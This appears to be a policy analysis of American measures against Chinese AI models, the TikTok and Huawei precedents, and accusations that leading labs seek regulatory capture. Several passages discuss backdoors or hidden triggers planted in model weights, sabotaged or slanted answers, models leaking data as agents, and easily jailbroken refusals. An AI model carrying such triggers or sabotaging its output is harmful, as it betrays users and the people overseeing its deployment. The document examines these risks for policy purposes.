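After returning to office, Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement while his administration arranged a sale, which closed on January 22, 2026. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reports that Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi firm MGX together took 45% of the new American company. ByteDance kept nearly 20%, and affiliates of its existing investors got almost a third. The sale valued the business at about $14 billion, roughly what analysts thought it earned from advertising in a year.

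The new company is responsible for protecting American data, and Oracle audits its compliance. But the company licenses its algorithm from ByteDance and retrains it on American data, which seems to conflict with a law that required an end to cooperation on the algorithm. The law let the president decide whether a sale was good enough.

In July 2026, Techdirt, a technology policy blog, reported that government lawyers had cleared federal employees to use TikTok again. The blog argued that the original fears were a "moral panic," because users still had the same app and ByteDance still had a large stake. But some legislators are still worried. Kommersant (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that TikTok was due to answer questions about its algorithm and data protection at a House committee's roundtable on December 15. The company had pulled out of a similar event in August.

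### Studies of the campaigns as securitization

Several scholars have used securitization theory to explain the campaign against Huawei, but they disagree about how much the technology itself motivated it. *5G Geopolitics* (Bilal, 2025) concludes that securitizing Huawei was a strategic move to curb the growing global influence of Chinese telecommunications companies. It also finds that governments responded differently to American pressure. Abdurrahim's student thesis, *Securitization Analysis of Huawei's Sales Ban Policy in the United States (2018-2024)*, reaches a similar conclusion and counts the Entity List as one of the exceptional measures.

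Friis and Lysne (2021), in *Huawei, 5G and Security*, give the technology more weight, arguing that the features of 5G made securitization more likely than it had been with 4G. This finding is more useful for AI because it means that how a product works can be part of the reason officials securitize it. It would also help explain why the 2012 warning had so little effect on carriers and the later campaign had so much.

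TikTok fits the theory less well. Trump's 2020 emergency orders were a clear attempt to bypass normal politics, and the courts blocked the first of them. The measure that survived was an ordinary law passed with large majorities from both parties. Trump then put off enforcing it for a year, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the threat justified closing an app with 170 million users.

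### How AI models compare

The TikTok case shaped the response to DeepSeek almost immediately. In February 2025, two House members introduced a bill to keep DeepSeek off government devices. National News Desk's *Lawmakers push to ban DeepSeek on government devices, mirroring TikTok concerns* (2025) reported that the bill followed an analysis of code that could send login details to China Mobile. The complaint concerned DeepSeek's own service, which, unlike downloaded weights, resembles TikTok in the ways that mattered to the Court.

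| | Huawei equipment | TikTok before the sale | A Chinese AI company's online service | Downloaded Chinese weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the vendor keep access? | Often, through updates and maintenance | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does data flow to China? | Officials feared it but never showed it publicly | Yes, according to the US government | Yes, in DeepSeek's case | No, unless the model acts as an agent and leaks it |
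| Can people trace and remove it? | Easy to find, slow and expensive to remove | Easy to find, and app stores can drop it | Fairly easy to find and block | Hard to trace, usually cheap to replace |
| Is there an American substitute? | No major one, though Nokia, Ericsson and Samsung compete | Yes, such as Instagram and YouTube | Yes, often at a higher price | Yes, but weaker or more expensive |

A supplier's continued access to its product matters most for sabotage. A supplier that maintains a phone network could send a harmful update years after the sale, when a crisis made it worthwhile. A developer that publishes weights would have to hide a fault in the model before release, without knowing who would use it, and somebody would later have to get the fault's trigger into text that the model reads. Customers who keep installing new versions give the developer more chances to introduce a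 fault, but they can test each version first.

Open weights also remove one of the British inspectors' difficulties, because a company can check without the developer's help that the file it tested is exactly the file it runs. But engineers can't yet read weights line by line as they can source code, so they depend on testing, which may miss a planted trigger.

The Court's reasoning about data in the TikTok case would give little support to a ban on weights that run on American servers, because the Chinese labs that released them would have no user data from those servers to hand over. The government would have to rely more on the danger of slanted or sabotaged answers. A court might well accept sabotage as a reason for a ban, but the concern about slanted answers is close to the content-manipulation argument that the justices avoided and Gorsuch distrusted.

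AI models are harder to trace than Huawei equipment, as the House committees warned, but they are easier to replace because the work doesn't involve removing hardware from cell towers. DoorDash estimated that replacing its most deeply embedded model would take up to six months, which is short compared with the FCC's program to replace Huawei equipment.

### Too late, or without proof

The House chairmen wrote of Huawei, ZTE and DJI that "in each case, the warning came early" and "the response came far too late." DJI is a Chinese company whose cheap drones spread to American police forces, farms and power companies before the government restricted new foreign models in December 2025. The removal program is evidence that delay was expensive, because Congress would have spent far less if rural carriers had bought other equipment in 2012, or if it had paid them the difference in price.

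But the cost of removing Huawei's equipment doesn't prove that removal was necessary. The chairmen treat the 2012 warning as correct because the government eventually acted on it, and the public record contains no attack that earlier removal would have prevented. Their best defense is that waiting for proof is risky, since the first clear evidence of a backdoor might be a phone network failing during a war. The British findings also support their case, because badly built equipment is dangerous no matter who exploits it.

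Critics draw the opposite lesson. Techdirt wrote in July 2026 that talk of banning Chinese models relied on "nearly identical arguments" to those used against TikTok, even though people can run and alter open weights without the Chinese developer. That is a fair objection to arguments about data, but a weaker one to the TikTok law, which rested on real data flows and legal powers, although the government never publicly showed that Beijing had used them. The lenient sale is evidence that officials cared less about the threat than they had claimed, but not that they invented it.

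The case for acting before there is proof is strongest when a product is dangerous to leave in place and expensive to remove later, as with equipment in a national phone network. Most uses of Chinese model weights are cheaper to reverse, so waiting for test results is less risky. The exceptions are models built so deeply into power, banking or defense systems that replacing them would take years, and companies can't identify these models unless they keep records of which ones their products contain.

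## Proposals to ban or restrict Chinese models in the United States

As of December 2026, American companies can still legally build products on almost any Chinese model. The rules in force mostly concern government computers, and DeepSeek in particular. Officials and legislators have proposed much broader measures, from requiring companies to disclose which Chinese models they use to making it a crime to import one. The table lists the main measures, roughly from narrowest to broadest.

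| Measure | App and online service | Downloaded weights | Products built on the model | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State and agency device bans | Banned on work devices | Depends on the wording | Mostly unaffected | In force |
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act | Banned on federal devices | Doubtful | Doubtful | Apparently not law |
| Defense authorization act, December 2025 | Banned in defense systems | Banned there too | Banned in defense contract work | Law |
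| Homeland Security order | Banned in civilian agencies | Banned there too | Banned there too | In force |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Banned in federal agencies | Banned there too | Unclear | Apparently not law |
| Disclosure plan | Allowed but disclosed | Allowed but disclosed | Unclear | Under discussion |
| Sanctions on developers | Payments and contracts stop | Legally uncertain | Legally uncertain | Threatened |
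| Senator Hawley's bill | Import banned | Import banned | Probably banned | Not law |

### Government devices

A government needs little legal authority to restrict what its employees install on their work phones. Texas banned DeepSeek from state devices on January 31, 2025. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026) lists similar bans in states including New York, Tennessee and Virginia, and at federal bodies including the Commerce Department and the Navy.

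A bill for the whole executive branch soon followed. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act in the House on February 7. The Senate version would give the White House budget office 60 days to write rules for removing the software, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. That version defines the banned software as the DeepSeek application and any successor application or service from High Flyer, the hedge fund that financed DeepSeek. The drafters seem to have had an app like TikTok in mind, and their definition might not cover downloaded weights that an agency runs inside an American supplier's software.

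Neither version appears to have become law. Any bill still pending will lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027.

### Government purchases

Procurement rules go further because they also bind companies that sell to the government. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025, required the Defense Department to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or High Flyer from its systems. It also barred contractors from using that AI in defense work, with waivers for purposes such as research and counterterrorism. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that another law passed that month also addressed DeepSeek in the intelligence agencies' national security systems.

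The bipartisan No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025, would replace bans on single companies with a list of AI developed by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body that reviews risks in government purchases, would compile the list, and agencies could not buy or use anything on it without an exception. A company could get its AI removed from the list by showing that no adversary government controls or influences the company, but Chinese companies would find this very hard to prove, however well they behaved. This bill doesn't appear to have become law either.

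### The Homeland Security order

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) acted against DeepSeek under an existing law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which created the Federal Acquisition Security Council. According to a notice on GovInfo, the government's document archive, a senior budget office official chairs the council, and its members include the Justice, Defense and Commerce departments. The council can only recommend orders. Crowell & Moring's *Off the Supply Chain* explains that DHS issues them for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for its own agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies.

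The law does not single out China. The first order under it, in September 2025, removed the products of Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company, from the intelligence agencies (Mayer Brown, *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*, 2025). A company that the council wants to exclude has 30 days to object and can challenge a final order in the federal appeals court in Washington.

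Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued the DeepSeek order on July 24, 2026, and the Federal Register published it on October 20. The order requires civilian agencies to "immediately" stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and to "immediately" remove what they already have. Woollacott (2026) reports in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* that the order also applies to federal contractors and subcontractors.

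According to Bot Mutiny, the order gives these reasons:

- DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives intelligence and cyber agencies wide access to private companies' infrastructure.
- Creating an account on DeepSeek's own service gives the company personal information and may let it track the user's device.
- Prompts from federal employees or vendors could send sensitive data to China, where it could produce "actionable intelligence."
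- Researchers have found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app.
- The models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities."

Only the last reason applies to weights that an agency runs on its own machines, and the order presents it as a possibility. Ordinary malware is unlikely, because DeepSeek publishes its weights in a file format that holds numbers and cannot run programs by itself. Code that comes with the weights could be harmful, but engineers can read it. The concern about "other security vulnerabilities" is a better argument, because CrowdStrike found that R1 wrote worse code when prompts mentioned Tibet.

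The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations." This clearly includes an American company's search tool that runs DeepSeek's weights on a server in Virginia. It is less clear whether it includes an accounting package that contains no AI but was partly written with DeepSeek's help, or the versions of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers and published, or the models other developers have built on those. Woollacott describes the ban as covering any technology built with the aid of DeepSeek's models, which would include all of these examples. The danger DHS describes exists in the search tool if the weights are faulty, but it is hard to see how it could persist in finished accounting software that has been tested normally.

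Agencies may also struggle to find products that use DeepSeek. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, calls third-party uses a major tracking challenge. Federal contract rules already require contractors to check for new orders at least once every three months, but a contractor can report a supplier's use of DeepSeek only if it knows about it.

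The order exempts national security systems and those that handle the most sensitive intelligence, which other authorities cover. Civilian agencies can ask for an exception within 60 days if they have a "compelling justification," such as a mission they could not otherwise carry out, and CISA decides whether to grant it. The notice does not specify when the 60 days start. If they started on July 24, they ended on September 22, four weeks before the public learned of the order, and a supplier that first heard of it in October was too late to ask its agency to apply.

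The order's ban is broad but covers only one developer, DeepSeek. Reuters reported in September that a federal website was using a model from Alibaba to help people search proposed regulations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Alibaba is subject to the same Chinese laws as DeepSeek, and the FBI had accused it of copying Anthropic's technology. If the ban is a response to Chinese law, there is no obvious reason to exclude Alibaba.

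### Disclosure by private companies

None of these rules applies to a private company that does no work for the government. On November 20, Reuters reported that the Treasury Department and the White House science office had discussed making such companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. AsiaOne's version of the report describes this as a "name and shame" approach, meant to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger business or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule.

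Airbnb, one of the companies the plan would cover, told Reuters that it ran "overwhelmingly" on American models and used its few Chinese ones through American providers. Thomson Reuters, which owns the news agency, also uses a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen, and says that it substantially retrained the model and runs it on its own infrastructure. A rule would have to specify whether a retrained model still counts as Chinese. If it always does, a reader comparing two companies' websites could not tell a company that had dealt with the model's censorship from one that had ignored it.

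Disclosure would help most in cases like Cursor's, where customers did not know the model came from Moonshot, and would help less when someone is asking Airbnb about a refund.

The administration would also need a legal basis, and one precedent could count against it. In 2014 a federal appeals court struck down part of a rule on minerals that help finance war in central Africa. That part required companies to state on their websites that certain products had not been "found to be DRC conflict free," and the court held that this violated their freedom of speech. A statement that a company uses Qwen is more factual and would be easier to defend. But the more openly officials describe the purpose as shaming, the more the requirement resembles the conflict minerals rule.

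Congress has considered a milder measure than a ban. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would have the government promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones.

### Trade blacklists and emergency powers

In July 2026, the month Kimi K3 was released, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration could sanction Chinese AI companies found guilty of stealing intellectual property through distillation. AsiaOne reported that officials had taken no such action by November 20.

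"Blacklisting" can refer to two different lists. One is the Commerce Department's Entity List, which limits what Americans may supply to a company but not whether they may use its products. Z.ai has been on it since January 2025, but 18 months later Hugging Face could still use its GLM-5.2 model. Adding Moonshot or DeepSeek would make it harder for them to train their next models but would not stop Americans from using the current ones.

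The Treasury Department's list of blocked companies is much more severe, because Americans may not do business with anyone on it. If Moonshot were added, they could no longer pay for its online service or negotiate a license with it. It is less certain whether they could download free weights that Moonshot had already published. Most of these sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president restrict foreign transactions during a declared emergency but not block "informational materials." Judges relied on that exception when they stopped Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. No court has decided whether model weights qualify. They are published data that anyone can copy, which favors the exception, but people use them to run a product, which counts against it.

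Another possible basis is a January 2023 law that provides for sanctions on foreigners who knowingly steal American trade secrets on a significant scale. This law would fit Bessent's complaint better than a general emergency would, but the government would have to show that Claude's answers, or the reasoning behind them, were trade secrets.

The widest existing emergency power is an executive order that Trump signed in May 2019. It lets the Commerce Department prohibit transactions in information technology from companies that a foreign adversary controls. The Federal Register (2019) lists a related presidential notice from May 2026. In 2024 the department used this power to stop Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, from selling or updating its software in the United States. That ban worked because antivirus software needs constant updates from its maker, whereas downloaded model weights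 keep working without updates.

A trade control is far easier to enforce on a closed model than on an open-weight one. When the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The restriction was clumsy, but it took effect because one company controlled access to the models, and nobody has that control over Kimi K3.

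### A general prohibition

The most sweeping proposal was also one of the first. On January 29, 2025, two days after Nvidia's record loss in market value, Republican Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. It would ban imports of AI technology and intellectual property developed in China, exports of American AI technology to China, and American investment in Chinese AI. It would also stop American companies from doing AI research with Chinese ones.

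The bill, which did not pass, treated an app that sends data to Hangzhou the same as a model file on an offline computer. Downloading R1 from a foreign website would plausibly have counted as importing it, and individuals who broke the law could have faced up to 20 years in prison. A researcher who downloaded the model to look for a backdoor would have run the same legal risk as a company that used it to serve customers.

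Regulators have banned other Chinese products without new legislation. BNN Bloomberg reports that the Federal Communications Commission banned imports of new models of Chinese drones and consumer routers. It could do this because these devices need its approval before sale in the United States. Model weights need no such approval, so a general ban on Chinese models would probably require either an act of Congress or the emergency powers.

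### The November recommendations

The House committees that investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker stopped well short of Hawley's bill. Their 12 recommendations fall under five headings, which the House Homeland Security Committee gives as building an American alternative, knowing "what is running," sharing threat information, imposing costs on illicit extraction, and setting durable rules with allies. Smalley names five of the recommendations:

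- Start an American open-weight AI initiative.
- Set a standard for establishing where models come from.
- Create an "AI bill of materials," which would list the models inside a product much as a food label lists ingredients.
- Bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.
- Evaluate Chinese models systematically.

Only the fourth of these is a ban. Its federal half would extend the approach of the DeepSeek order to every Chinese developer. Its other half would, for the first time, bar some private companies, such as electricity suppliers, from using Chinese models for certain jobs. Its effect would depend heavily on the definition of "sensitive," because a tampered model could do serious damage if it controlled a substation but not if it drafted the utility's job advertisements.

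The bill of materials may be the most useful item because several of the other measures depend on it. For example, an agency has to know which models it has before it can remove one. The record would also help if an American model turned out to be faulty. John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee, also welcomed the administration's disclosure plan and told Reuters that risks remain even when companies run Chinese models on their own infrastructure.

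### Restrictions in other countries

Several American allies acted against DeepSeek within weeks of R1's release, mostly over its app and online service.

Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data on January 30, 2025, after the company claimed that European law did not apply to it. The authority had taken similar action against an American company in 2023, when it temporarily blocked OpenAI's ChatGPT. Taiwan barred government agencies, public schools and state-owned companies from using DeepSeek. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems and devices on February 4, 2025, but left private citizens free to use them.

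South Korea's foreign, trade and defense ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers that month, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The country's privacy regulator also had the app withdrawn from app stores, then let it return in April after DeepSeek changed how it handled personal data.

The Italian and South Korean regulators acted under privacy laws that bind companies from any country, and the South Korean regulator gave DeepSeek a way to return to the market. The American order is based largely on the location of DeepSeek's servers and the powers of the Chinese government. DeepSeek could perhaps move some servers, but doing so would not change the government's powers under Chinese law.

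### Which charge each measure answers

Device bans effectively address the part of the fourth charge that concerns data, because federal employees who don't use DeepSeek's app can't send federal secrets to Hangzhou through it. Procurement bans also protect against hidden faults, but they rule out models that may have none. That tradeoff is reasonable for a weapons system, but less justified for a website that searches public documents.

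Sanctions would punish a developer for building a model by copying, but they would not make the model less dangerous. Disclosure and an American alternative mainly address dependence, which is more a trade problem than a safety problem.

The bans would not address weak safeguards or irreversible release, the two charges that safety researchers care about most. None of them would make a Chinese developer train better refusals or test for dangerous abilities, because they would apply to Chinese models regardless of how safe they are. No American rule can recall published weights either. China's own draft export controls would do more to limit future releases than anything in the November report that Smalley lists.

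### Malicious users and a common safety test

In July, Amodei objected that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not affect criminals. The evidence so far supports him. The attacker in the South Korean bank breaches probably bought access to DeepSeek through a reseller, which no American procurement rule would have prevented. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the capable models that anyone can download. The US government could order Hugging Face to take them down, but Alibaba runs its own model-sharing site.

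One possible argument for a ban is that American customers give Chinese labs money to build their next models. This applies mainly to companies that pay for an online service, and much less to those that use free weights, such as Airbnb. A ban could even help attackers, who would keep GLM-5.2 while a company in Hugging Face's position would have to investigate a break-in without it.

The objection that criminals would ignore a ban applies only to the claim that banning business use would defend against hackers or bioweapons. It doesn't apply to rules on government devices, which protect lawful users from a risky product even if criminals ignore them.

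The main alternative, which Amodei and Just Security each support in some form, is to make every capable model pass the same safety test, wherever it was developed. Judging by the jailbreak results, DeepSeek V4-Pro would probably fail such a test, but xAI's Grok 4.5 might fail too. If testers first removed the refusals from open models, an American open model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 would fail whenever GLM-5.3 did. A common test is fairer than a rule based on nationality, and it gives Chinese developers that want American customers a reason to make their models safer.

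A model that failed the test would still be available abroad, as it would under a ban. Security teams might also lose access to a model like GLM-5.2 unless regulators made exceptions for them. Testing a model's behavior can't establish where a company stores its users' data, what Beijing might order the company to do next year, or whether the weights contain a hidden trigger. Those doubts may justify excluding Chinese models from power grids and defense ministries even if they pass. A common test and a record of which model is in use would address most of the demonstrated danger for a company that answers questions about holiday rentals.

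## Whether the charge protects leading American labs from competition

A ban on Chinese models would do little to stop criminals, but it would make companies like Airbnb replace some of the models they use. Some of that business would go to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Critics think the leading labs know this, and accuse them of seeking regulatory capture.

### Butter makers and bootleggers

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation because a government can do things for a firm that it cannot do itself, such as keeping out new competitors or holding back substitutes. Butter makers, in his example, would like the government to suppress margarine and encourage bread. Firms often get such regulation because each stands to gain a lot, while millions of customers each lose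 too little to organize against it.

In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, explained why such rules often have respectable supporters as well. Some American states made liquor stores close on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, gained because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a reason they could state in public. The two groups did not have to cooperate.

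DeepSeek's models are easy to jailbreak no matter who profits from pointing it out. A competitor's self-interest can show in the remedy it supports. A bootlegger could truthfully tell legislators that drink ruins families, but closing the legal stores on Sunday would not keep people sober if he were still selling. It is more useful to ask whether a proposed rule would make the models harder to jailbreak or would mainly move customers from one seller to another.

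### The argument and the prices

The capture argument has four premises:

1. Cheap open models threaten the revenue of closed labs.
2. Those labs promote the charge that the challengers are dangerous.
3. The government responds by restricting the challengers.
4. The restrictions do not make people safer.

It concludes that the charge works as protection for the leading labs, whatever the people making it believe.

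Prices support the first premise, though less strongly for OpenAI than for Anthropic. Willison reproduced figures from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which put the average cost of a task at $0.94 with Kimi K3, $1.04 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 with Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Kimi K3 cost about half as much as Opus 4.8 but only about a tenth less than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Price is only part of the threat. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Fortune (2026) that American companies choose Chinese models because of their cost and because engineers can train them further for a particular job. Lambert thinks strong open models reduce the closed labs' valuations and the profit they can reinvest. He considers this good for society, partly because it spreads power among more companies.

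Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, sees no problem for the government to solve when free models compete with paid ones. Free models do little harm to the leading labs if customers keep paying for the best models, and losing those customers would be ordinary competition. Stout also doubts that giving away weights is predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to ruin its competitors and raises prices later. A lab that has published its weights would struggle to recover its losses, because customers could keep using the free version. But the lab could keep its next model closed, so this argument does not fully answer the House committees' worry about dependence.

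### Dean Ball's post

The clearest public argument about capture began on July 17, 2026, the day after Kimi K3's release, when Dean Ball posted observations about the model on X. Ball had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and had joined OpenAI that month as head of strategic futures. The blogger onusoz (2026) reposted his observations in full.

Ball called Kimi K3 a very good model and doubted that distillation explained its performance. He thought open models this capable made the world slightly more dangerous, but not enough for people to notice. His main objection was economic. He thought free models discourage investment in better ones, and that a world dominated by free models would probably end in "full AI communism," with the state supplying AI as a public service.

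He then guessed that the Trump administration would eventually see that its best strategy was "to create large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese open-weight models. It would not need a ban, because agencies could get regulated companies to back away by issuing informal warnings, such as a Federal Reserve bulletin about possible backdoors. "It needn't be that well justified," he wrote. He added that the government probably shouldn't frighten the big cloud companies into dropping Chinese models, because startups would then turn to "sketchier providers."

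David Sacks asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026). On July 19 Sacks wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition" and had "laid their cards on the table," as Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported. That weekend Ball clarified that he was not recommending "ill-justified soft-law discouragement" of Chinese models, but he did not retract his prediction that the administration would adopt that strategy.

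The original post can be read as a forecast or as advice. Ball wrote "I would guess," which is how people introduce a forecast, but he also explained how much risk the government should create and whom it should avoid scaring, which sounds more like advice.

Ball's post is weak evidence about OpenAI. He and the company both said he was not speaking for it. An OpenAI spokesperson took a different position in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*: "Advances in Chinese open-weight models are not an argument against openness." OpenAI also signed the July open letter about a week after the post.

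The post is better evidence about how a policy could protect the leading labs without a ban. Ball knew the administration from the inside, and he expected a poorly justified warning to be enough. A week later, Homeland Security issued an order against DeepSeek stating that the company's models "may contain malware." That is the sort of warning Ball described, though nothing suggests that he influenced the order.

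Ball's economic complaint is also nearly the opposite of a safety complaint, because people who think frontier AI development poses the greatest danger would be pleased if open models slowed investment in it.

### Lobbying, in public and in private

According to AI Directory, Anthropic reported spending $1.6 million on lobbying in the first three months of 2026, up from $360,000 a year earlier, and OpenAI reported $1 million, up from $560,000. This spending covered many subjects, including copyright and government purchasing, and predates Kimi K3. The figures show that the labs had growing access to officials, but not what the labs told them about Chinese models.

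Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $26 million to a political committee that supports Trump, ten times what the two companies together reported for that quarter. But *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that when reporters questioned him on July 23, he made clear, without quite saying so, that he did not support a ban.

Accounts differ on who privately lobbied for restrictions on Chinese open models. The Decoder cited the New York Times as reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI were both doing so. 凤凰网科技's *美媒：OpenAI游说美国限制中国开源模型，黄仁勋马斯克公开反对* (2026), a Chinese summary of the newspaper's reporting, said that both companies were raising concerns with regulators but that only OpenAI's allies were quietly pushing for restrictions. The difference matters because a company can warn officials about a risk without asking for restrictions.

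The most damaging claim came from a person close to the administration, who told Axios that leading labs "or their allies" proposed a ban on open-source models every three to five months. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) and PPC Land both repeated the claim, but its only source is that one anonymous person. Amodei's statement that Anthropic had never advocated a ban is false if Anthropic was among the labs that made these proposals, but could be true if only allies made them.

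It is also unclear who the Baptists are here. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* observes that most AI safety organizations, the obvious candidates, have stayed "quietly neutral" on open weights. The moral pressure has come more from legislators and security officials who worry about China. Some employees of frontier labs are sincerely worried too, and have asked for measures that would slow their own employers first. More than 1,200 of them signed a petition in July asking Washington to help create international tools for slowing AI development, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

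### What the government did

The third premise, that the charge leads to policy, is only partly true. In 2025 the administration considered putting several Chinese labs on the Entity List, publishing a security advisory about them, and making American companies that hosted Chinese models accept liability for any breach. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all three plans, Axios reported.

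Kimi K3 revived the idea of a ban, but the administration backed off after technology companies objected, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The government's framework for reviewing new models states that it does not restrict open models after their release, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported.

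Stigler's theory helps explain the retreat, because the losers from a ban would have had much more at stake than scattered customers do. They included Nvidia and Microsoft, which can lobby as well as any AI lab. They also included nearly 200 startups, which warned that a ban would kill hundreds of companies and hand the market to Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*).

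The restriction that took effect fits the capture argument poorly. The Homeland Security order removed DeepSeek from civilian agencies but did not cover Moonshot, whose model had just caused the alarm. In June the government had also restricted Anthropic's strongest models, which is hard to explain if Anthropic controls its regulators. Later measures fit the argument better, since the September advisory on distillation and the threat of sanctions both address a complaint the labs had made.

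### Whether restrictions would make people safer

The accused labs and their accusers largely agree in opposing a general ban. Amodei doubted that such bans would reduce misuse, and he called them "protectionist" in Anthropic's July statement. He wrote that they would shield American AI companies from competition, but that this had never been his goal.

Stout thinks restrictions could even make security worse, because a lab that lost less business to copies would have less reason to keep copiers out of its service. That effect is probably small, since Anthropic has worked hard to block distillers without any such protection.

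A commentary in Fortune (2026) suggested that the only reason to ban open models near the frontier may be anti-competitive. It dismissed the worry about data going to China, which is weak when the weights run on American servers. But it did not address hidden faults in the weights, which could justify keeping Chinese models out of a power grid even if nobody profited from the rule.

### Testing the labs' motives

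Nobody can observe a company's motives directly, but a sincere proposal is more likely to burden the company that makes it, to come before the competitive threat, and to apply to domestic rivals as well as foreign ones.

Anthropic's call for mandatory safety testing does well on all of these. In June 2026 the company proposed letting the government block frontier models that fail independent tests, with penalties tied to global revenue, Axios reported. Claude would be among the first models tested, and the rule would also cover OpenAI, Google and xAI. Such a penalty would cost Anthropic far more than it would cost Moonshot. Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that open weights were fine only up to a certain scale, well before any Chinese open model threatened his business. In Massachusetts, Anthropic supported a version of a safety bill that required independent testing every six months, while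 OpenAI endorsed a version without that requirement, according to Axios.

Even so, a rule that applies to everyone can favor its backers. A 1977 change to American air pollution law led regulators to require new coal power plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulfur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulfur coal. Environmentalists supported the change. Eastern mining interests did too, because cleaner western coal lost much of its advantage.

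Mandatory AI tests could work similarly. Anthropic already pays for extensive testing and can put filters around Claude, whereas the developer of an open model would have to pass with the weights alone. Whether this would be unfair depends on how dangerous open models are. If open models of that strength are riskier, the test would only remove an advantage their developers gained by leaving others to bear the risk.

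Anthropic's other two requests look more self-interested. Keeping advanced chips out of China and cracking down on distillation would do Anthropic little harm and would mainly hurt its Chinese competitors. Amodei wrote that distillation can bring China within a few months of the American frontier, so stopping it would also protect Anthropic's commercial lead. In his favor, he had argued for blocking authoritarian countries' access to chips in an October 2024 essay, three months before R1 was released. His co-founder Jack Clark also gave open models more credit than someone running a purely commercial campaign would. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) predicted that releasing Kimi K3's weights would have "a vast range of positive effects" as well as unknown risks.

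OpenAI's record is more mixed. In 2019, before it had a commercial product to protect or faced a threat from Chinese labs, it delayed releasing the full weights of its GPT-2 model because it feared misuse. In a March 2024 comment to the Commerce Department, OpenAI (2024) wrote that progress relies on "innovation and free market competition." But its March 2025 complaint about DeepSeek counts against it, because the complaint concerned only a foreign competitor and would have required nothing of OpenAI itself. The complaint also came after R1, though this proves little, since nobody could have complained about R1 before it existed. OpenAI now wants open models to operate within a national framework, but Axios reported that it had not spelled out how that would work, so it is unclear whom the framework would burden.

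### The interests behind openness

Many defenders of open models benefit when more people use them, just as Stigler's butter makers wanted more bread because people buy butter to put on it. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, and Forlini notes that open models could become more important to the company as OpenAI and Anthropic try to depend less on its chips. Microsoft and Google sell access to models through their cloud services. Replit, which builds its product on other companies' models, told Forlini that it would welcome "some price pressure."

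Investors have similar reasons. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which both signed the July letter, back startups that would save money if models were cheap. Sacks is also an AI investor. Moonshot gains from publishing its weights too, because other companies can serve customers that it can't. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions within days of Kimi K3's release because it had run out of computing power.

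These companies do no better on the tests of motive. The letter asks the government to avoid early restrictions on open models, and most signatories would lose nothing if it did. The letter also asks for more computing power for startups and researchers, PPC Land reported, and much of the money spent on it would probably go to chip makers and cloud companies that signed.

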